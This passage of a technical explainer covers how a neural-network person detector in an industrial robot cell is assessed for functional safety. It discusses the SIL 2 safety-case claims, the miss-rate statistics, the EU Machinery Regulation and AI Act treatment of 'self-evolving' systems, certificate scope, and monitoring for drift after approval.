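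| Test report | Test plan with its date, entries, misses, confidence bound | Whether the test ran only once, and how many entries were independent |
| Safety case | The argument that connects all of this to SIL 2 | Which claim would bring down the whole argument if it were wrong |

Some of these checks take little effort. A checksum, a short number computed from the weights file, changes if anyone alters a single weight. If the checksum in the test report matches the one in the machine, the network is the same. The assessor can also rerun the network on the stored test images, which takes about five hours for 120,000 entries with three images each, at 0.05 seconds per image. This would expose a wrong total or too lenient a count of late detections. It can't show whether the staged entries resemble real ones, which is a matter of judgement.

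### How independent the assessor has to be

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets a minimum distance between assessor and developer, which grows with the SIL.

| SIL | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person who did not work on the stage under assessment |
| 2 | Such a person, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
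| 4 | A separate organisation |

The stricter option applies when the developers have little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually new or complex. A learned detector fits that description, so the cell needs assessment by at least a separate department. Few machine builders have a second department that understands both PFH calculations and training data, so most will probably hire a testing organisation.

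IEC lists new requirements on levels of independence and more detailed requirements on people's competence among the changes in the third edition. The competence requirements may be harder to meet, because an assessor with long experience in safety controllers may never have examined a training set.

### The safety case for the robot cell

The cell's safety case is easiest to make for the design in which a certified laser scanner stops the robot and the network takes over only while the builder mutes the scanner for a pallet. Six claims support the top claim, which is that the function fails to stop the robot for a person fewer than 10⁻⁶ times an hour while the cell is within its operating domain.

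| Claim | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SIL 2 / PL d is the right target | Risk graph, log of entries | More than four entries an hour |
| 2. The hardware fails dangerously less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour | PFH calculation, manufacturers' failure rates | A computer without published failure rates |
| 3. The scanner detects everyone who enters while it is active | Scanner certificate, rod test on site | Someone moves a fence and leaves a gap |
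| 4. At most 1 per cent of entries happen during muting | A month's log with no more than 4 such entries in 960 | Workers change their habits |
| **5. During muting, the network misses fewer than one person in 40,000 (weakest link)** | 120,000 staged entries beside a moving pallet, none missed | The staged entries are not independent, or not like real ones |
| 6. The installed cell stays within the tested conditions | Operating-domain monitor, site test, change control | A condition that nobody listed |

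The numbers in claims 2, 4 and 5 use the entire budget. Multiplying two entries an hour by 0.01 and by 1 in 40,000 gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses an hour, and the budget allows the hardware the same rate.

Claim 5 is the weakest because the 120,000 entries come from 400 participants, 300 each. If entries by the same person had a correlation of only 0.01, the test would be equivalent to about 30,000 independent entries, and the bound would rise to one miss in 10,000, four times the limit. If detection depended only on the person, the bound would be 0.75 per cent, 300 times the limit. The assessor cannot tell from a test without misses which case is closer to the truth, because estimating the correlation requires misses.

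The developer can recruit more people, but it is better to make the argument depend less on the claim. The workspace limit confines the robot to the rear of the cell until the scanner shows that the area around the pallet is clear, so the argument no longer needs claims 4 and 5. An assessor might well accept the cell on that condition and reconsider it after a year of recorded entries, but the approved safety function would not include the network.

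### European machinery law from January 2027

In early December 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview from a maker of CE-marking software, machinery placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale. This applies to each unit separately, so a cell that leaves the factory in February 2027 has to meet the new law even if an identical one shipped in December.

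Annex I of the regulation lists products that need special approval procedures. According to the European Parliament's summary, Part A contains six categories for which an outside assessment is compulsory. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The sixth is machines with such a system built in, for which the assessment covers only that system.

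The assessment is carried out by a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised and reported to the European Commission. In the usual procedure, it examines the technical documents and a specimen and then issues a type-examination certificate. Zoder (2026) points out in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230* that software that performs a safety function is now a safety component in its own right. A company that sells only a trained person detector therefore has the duties of a manufacturer.

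### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

A detector that keeps learning inside the machine clearly belongs in Part A. The cell's detector has fixed weights, and specialists disagree about it.

Zoder, who represented Austria in the drafting of the 2006 directive, holds that fully trained AI falls outside both categories, and refers to recital 55 of the regulation. He also quotes a passage from Annex III requiring that control systems with self-evolving behaviour do not make a machine act beyond its defined task and range of movement. This rule fits his reading because it makes most sense if the behaviour can still change.

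Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the opposite view. It argues that the evolution happened during training and shows up in operation, in decision boundaries that nobody wrote down. The systems it lists as affected include pre-trained classification networks and reinforcement-learning systems frozen after training. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* describes this as a capability-based approach, in which a system's adaptability matters more than when it learned.

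Zoder's reading fits the wording better. A network that always gives the same output for the same image has not evolved since the sale, and on Intertek's reading the words "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "machine learning". Intertek has a point about the risk, because a frozen network is just as opaque and just as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. Both sides also have money at stake, since testing companies sell the assessments that the broad reading would require, and manufacturers would avoid paying for them under the narrow one.

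In their *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' associations list the interpretation of the two AI categories in Annex I among their concerns. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, replied that Annex I is clear and that assessment by a notified body is crucial for workers' safety. But ETUC describes the machines as "using self-evolving behavior", so its reply does not settle whether the categories cover a frozen network.

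The Commission's guide to the regulation is the most likely place to find an answer. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters for provisional publication on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. In October, the editors had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding, but notified bodies and authorities usually follow such guides.

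The answer matters more to some makers than to others. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people. Their makers can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards whose references the Commission has published, so following them counts as proof of conformity. No harmonised standard does this for a learned detector, so a company that sells one as a separate device needs a notified body on either reading.

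If fixed weights count as self-evolving, a builder that trains a detector for its own cells and never sells it separately must have a notified body assess the detector. If they don't, the builder can assess the cell without a notified body and sign the declaration. The least experienced developers would then face the least scrutiny, which is unlikely to have been the intention.

Until the guide settles the matter, the builder would be wise to apply to a notified body voluntarily, if it can find one. In slides from June 2026, Zoder describes a lack of guidance and testing bodies and reports efforts to postpone the AI procedures by at least 24 months. IBF Solutions notes that in March the industry associations had already dropped their own call to postpone the AI provisions, without giving reasons. ETUC points out that notified bodies can be accredited without harmonised standards, on the basis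 of a review of their procedures. They would still need people who can judge a training set.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on makers of high-risk AI systems. An AI safety component is high-risk if its product falls under one of the listed product laws and must undergo third-party assessment. Machinery was on the list, so a cell builder would have had to comply with both the AI Act and machinery law.

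The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so only a handful of the Act's articles still apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new provisions, which require them to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

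The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to parts whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the cell, the detector that triggers the protective stop is a safety component, but a network that counts pallets is not. A network that slows the robot early to avoid full stops is probably excluded too, provided the scanner's safety distance is calculated for the robot's full speed.

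| Date | What changes for the robot cell |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, with compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies, with security rules for hardware and software |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation must apply |

Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the first of these dates has not moved, although many accounts describe the Omnibus as a delay. Notified bodies will therefore have to assess self-evolving components for about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements exist. Under the Omnibus, machines that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act count in the meantime as meeting the AI requirements of the Machinery Regulation. Only one such standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to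 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The German machine builders' association VDMA had wanted this change, but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might create more confusion than it removed. Frozen networks remain one source of confusion. An AI component is high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment, so if a builder's own frozen detector needs none, the 2028 requirements will not apply to it either.

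Under the AI Act, a type of high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply may continue to be sold until its design changes significantly. It is still open whether the Commission will adopt the same rule for machinery. If it does, a maker who retrains a detector in the autumn of 2028 could lose an exemption that it would have kept by leaving the detector unchanged.

### The United States

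The United States has no counterpart to the CE mark for machines, and no federal authority approves a protective device for a robot cell before it is sold. The employer has the main duty and is required by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to guard machine hazards. Voluntary standards, such as the ANSI B11 series for machinery and R15.06 for robots, are used to judge what is adequate. Manufacturers still often obtain a SIL or PL certificate because customers ask for one.

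A legal requirement for outside assessment can block a technique if nobody offers the assessment. Since 1988, the US regulator OSHA has allowed a light curtain to start the stroke of a mechanical power press, but only if an approved third party validates the installation. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had obtained that approval, so employers had no lawful way to use the technique.

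### What existing certificates cover

A label such as "SIL 2" on an AI camera can refer to very different things, so a buyer needs to know which part the testing body examined.

| Subject of the certificate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or processor hardware | Random faults are rare enough, and diagnostics find most of them | Whether the network detects people |
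| A conventional protective path beside the network | The machine stops without the network's help | How good the network is, which does not matter if the path covers every entry |
| The network's detection | An assessor accepted the evidence on missed detections for one version and one operating domain | The accepted miss rate, unless the certificate states it |

The humanoid robot at Siemens is an example of the conventional path. Ding and colleagues built its protective stop from a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a fail-safe controller, all certified components that can reach PL e. For comparison, they cite a Siemens reference design whose detection part, an emergency stop button, has a PFH of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The robot has a laser sensor that makes it stop for obstacles, but the team left this sensor out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level,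 diagnostics or independence. They also do not claim a certificate for the complete chain, because the robot's onboard computer, which receives the stop signal, is not safety-rated.

New types of sensor do get certified. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on a device that is new because it observes a space with sound instead of light. An ultrasonic sensor can respond to anything that reflects sound, so a tester can check it with test objects, as with a laser scanner. Its certificate is therefore not a precedent for a network that has to tell a person from a pallet, whatever software processes the echoes.

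Neither case involves a certificate for a neural network's ability to detect people, though such certificates may exist. A public certificate typically names the product, the standard and the level. The maker and the testing body keep the detailed report, which would show whether the assessor examined the network's missed detections. A buyer should ask for the safety manual and look for the version of the weights, the operating domain, the response time and a limit on missed detections. If these are missing, the certificate probably covers the hardware or a conventional path.

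### The testing bodies' AI programmes

Several testing bodies started or announced AI programmes in 2026. On 26 November, TÜV-Verband, the association of the German TÜV testing companies, announced the companies' first joint certification programme, which will go into regular operation in 2027 (*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). It is meant to let companies show which quality and safety requirements an AI system meets in actual use. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector, and none of them tested the programme on a machine's protective stop.

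TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises independent certification of AI systems under the name TRUSTIFAI, which is already available to companies. Such a certificate could support a safety case, for instance on the developer's data management, but it does not replace a functional safety assessment, which has to connect the network to a PFH limit.

*德企TÜV SÜD与埃森哲联合英伟达推进物理AI安全认证*, a report by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), describes a joint project of TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Accenture that uses technology from the chip maker Nvidia. The project is a concept for assessing factories and warehouses in layers, from the layout through the robot fleet to the single robot, with simulation and AI agents. TÜV SÜD expects that plants could start production up to 30 per cent earlier, and it still carries out the independent assessment itself. Simulation can find a badly placed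 scanner before anyone builds the cell, but it is a weak basis for claiming a low miss rate.

### Watching the detector after approval

Everything the assessor accepted applies to one set of weights, so the cell's computer should calculate their checksum at every start and keep the robot switched off if it differs from the approved one. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to keep a tracing log for at least five years. The log records interventions and the versions of safety software installed after the sale. Self-evolving systems must also store data on their safety-related decisions for a year. A maker of a frozen detector should do the same voluntarily, because without such records nobody can reconstruct why the robot kept moving.

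The miss rate can change even though the weights are fixed, for example when the factory buys new overalls. Engineers call such a change in the inputs drift. If drift raised the miss rate tenfold, from one in 40,000 to one in 4,000, a monthly check with 299 staged entries would very likely not detect it. Detecting it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 12,000 entries.

The scanner can help because it confirms every entry outside muting. A single cell has about 950 of these a month, so at the higher rate a miss would occur about once in four months. A hundred cells with the same drift would produce about 24 misses a month, which would be obvious. If only one site has drifted, though, its one miss in four months may be dismissed as chance.

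The scores of the people the detector finds give an earlier warning. If workers at one site used to score 0.9 on average and now score 0.7, something has changed, even if the detector has not missed anyone yet. In the safety plan, the maker can set a limit for this change and a response, such as keeping the robot at the rear during muting until someone finds the cause. These scores won't reveal a rare kind of person whom the detector never finds, because such a person never scores above the threshold.

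Reporting duties mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of marketed products if the risk warrants it and, where necessary, to keep a register of complaints, defective products and recalls. The AI Act's incident rules, which the Commission has to carry over by August 2028, give a manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. If the system fails to detect a worker who then steps back unhurt, that is not a serious incident under these rules. The manufacturer therefore needs a contract that obliges operators to report near misses and send the images.

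Zoder explains that even after approval, a member state can demand corrective measures, withdrawal or a recall if a product endangers people despite meeting every requirement of the regulation.

### What a change obliges the maker to repeat

| Change | What stays valid | What the maker has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Hardware calculation, zone, stopping time | Threshold, robustness tests, the full miss test with people and images not used before, site test, claim 5 |
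| New threshold, same weights | As above, and the training record | Miss test on fresh data, count of false stops |
| New camera model | Robot's stopping time, scanner certificate | Response time, separation distance, hardware calculation, image checks, and the miss test, since the network receives different images |
| New site within the operating domain | Weights and general miss test | Entry rate and risk graph, share of entries during muting, separation distance, several hundred staged entries |
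| New site or clothing outside the domain | Hardware calculation | New data, a separate test for the new condition, probably retraining |

A change in the first row requires a 28-day miss test, so a maker who retrains twice a year spends 56 days on that test alone. The maker may get partial credit at best for the old version's record. If a notified body has certified the type, the maker also has to inform it of any change that could affect conformity, and may need an addition to the certificate. It is therefore sensible to collect improvements for a year or two and release them together, unless a known cause of misses is dangerous enough to justify taking the detector out of the safety function in the meantime.

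Operators can also change a machine, and European law uses the concept of substantial modification to decide who is then responsible. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the new definitions require anyone who modifies a machine to assess the risk. According to Zoder's slides, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires further protection. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures for stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a modification becomes the manufacturer and takes on all the manufacturer's duties, except private users who alter a machine for their own use.

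The definition clearly applies if the operator cuts a second opening into the fence and has to connect another scanner to the safety controller. It is harder to apply to software. If the operator retrains the network with pictures of its own staff and the new version misses more people who crawl, the risk has risen. But no one can tell whether the cell now needs another protective device without measuring the miss rate, which an operator who skipped the tests will not have done. The checksum is the better safeguard here because it prevents the robot from starting with unapproved weights, however the operator interprets the law.
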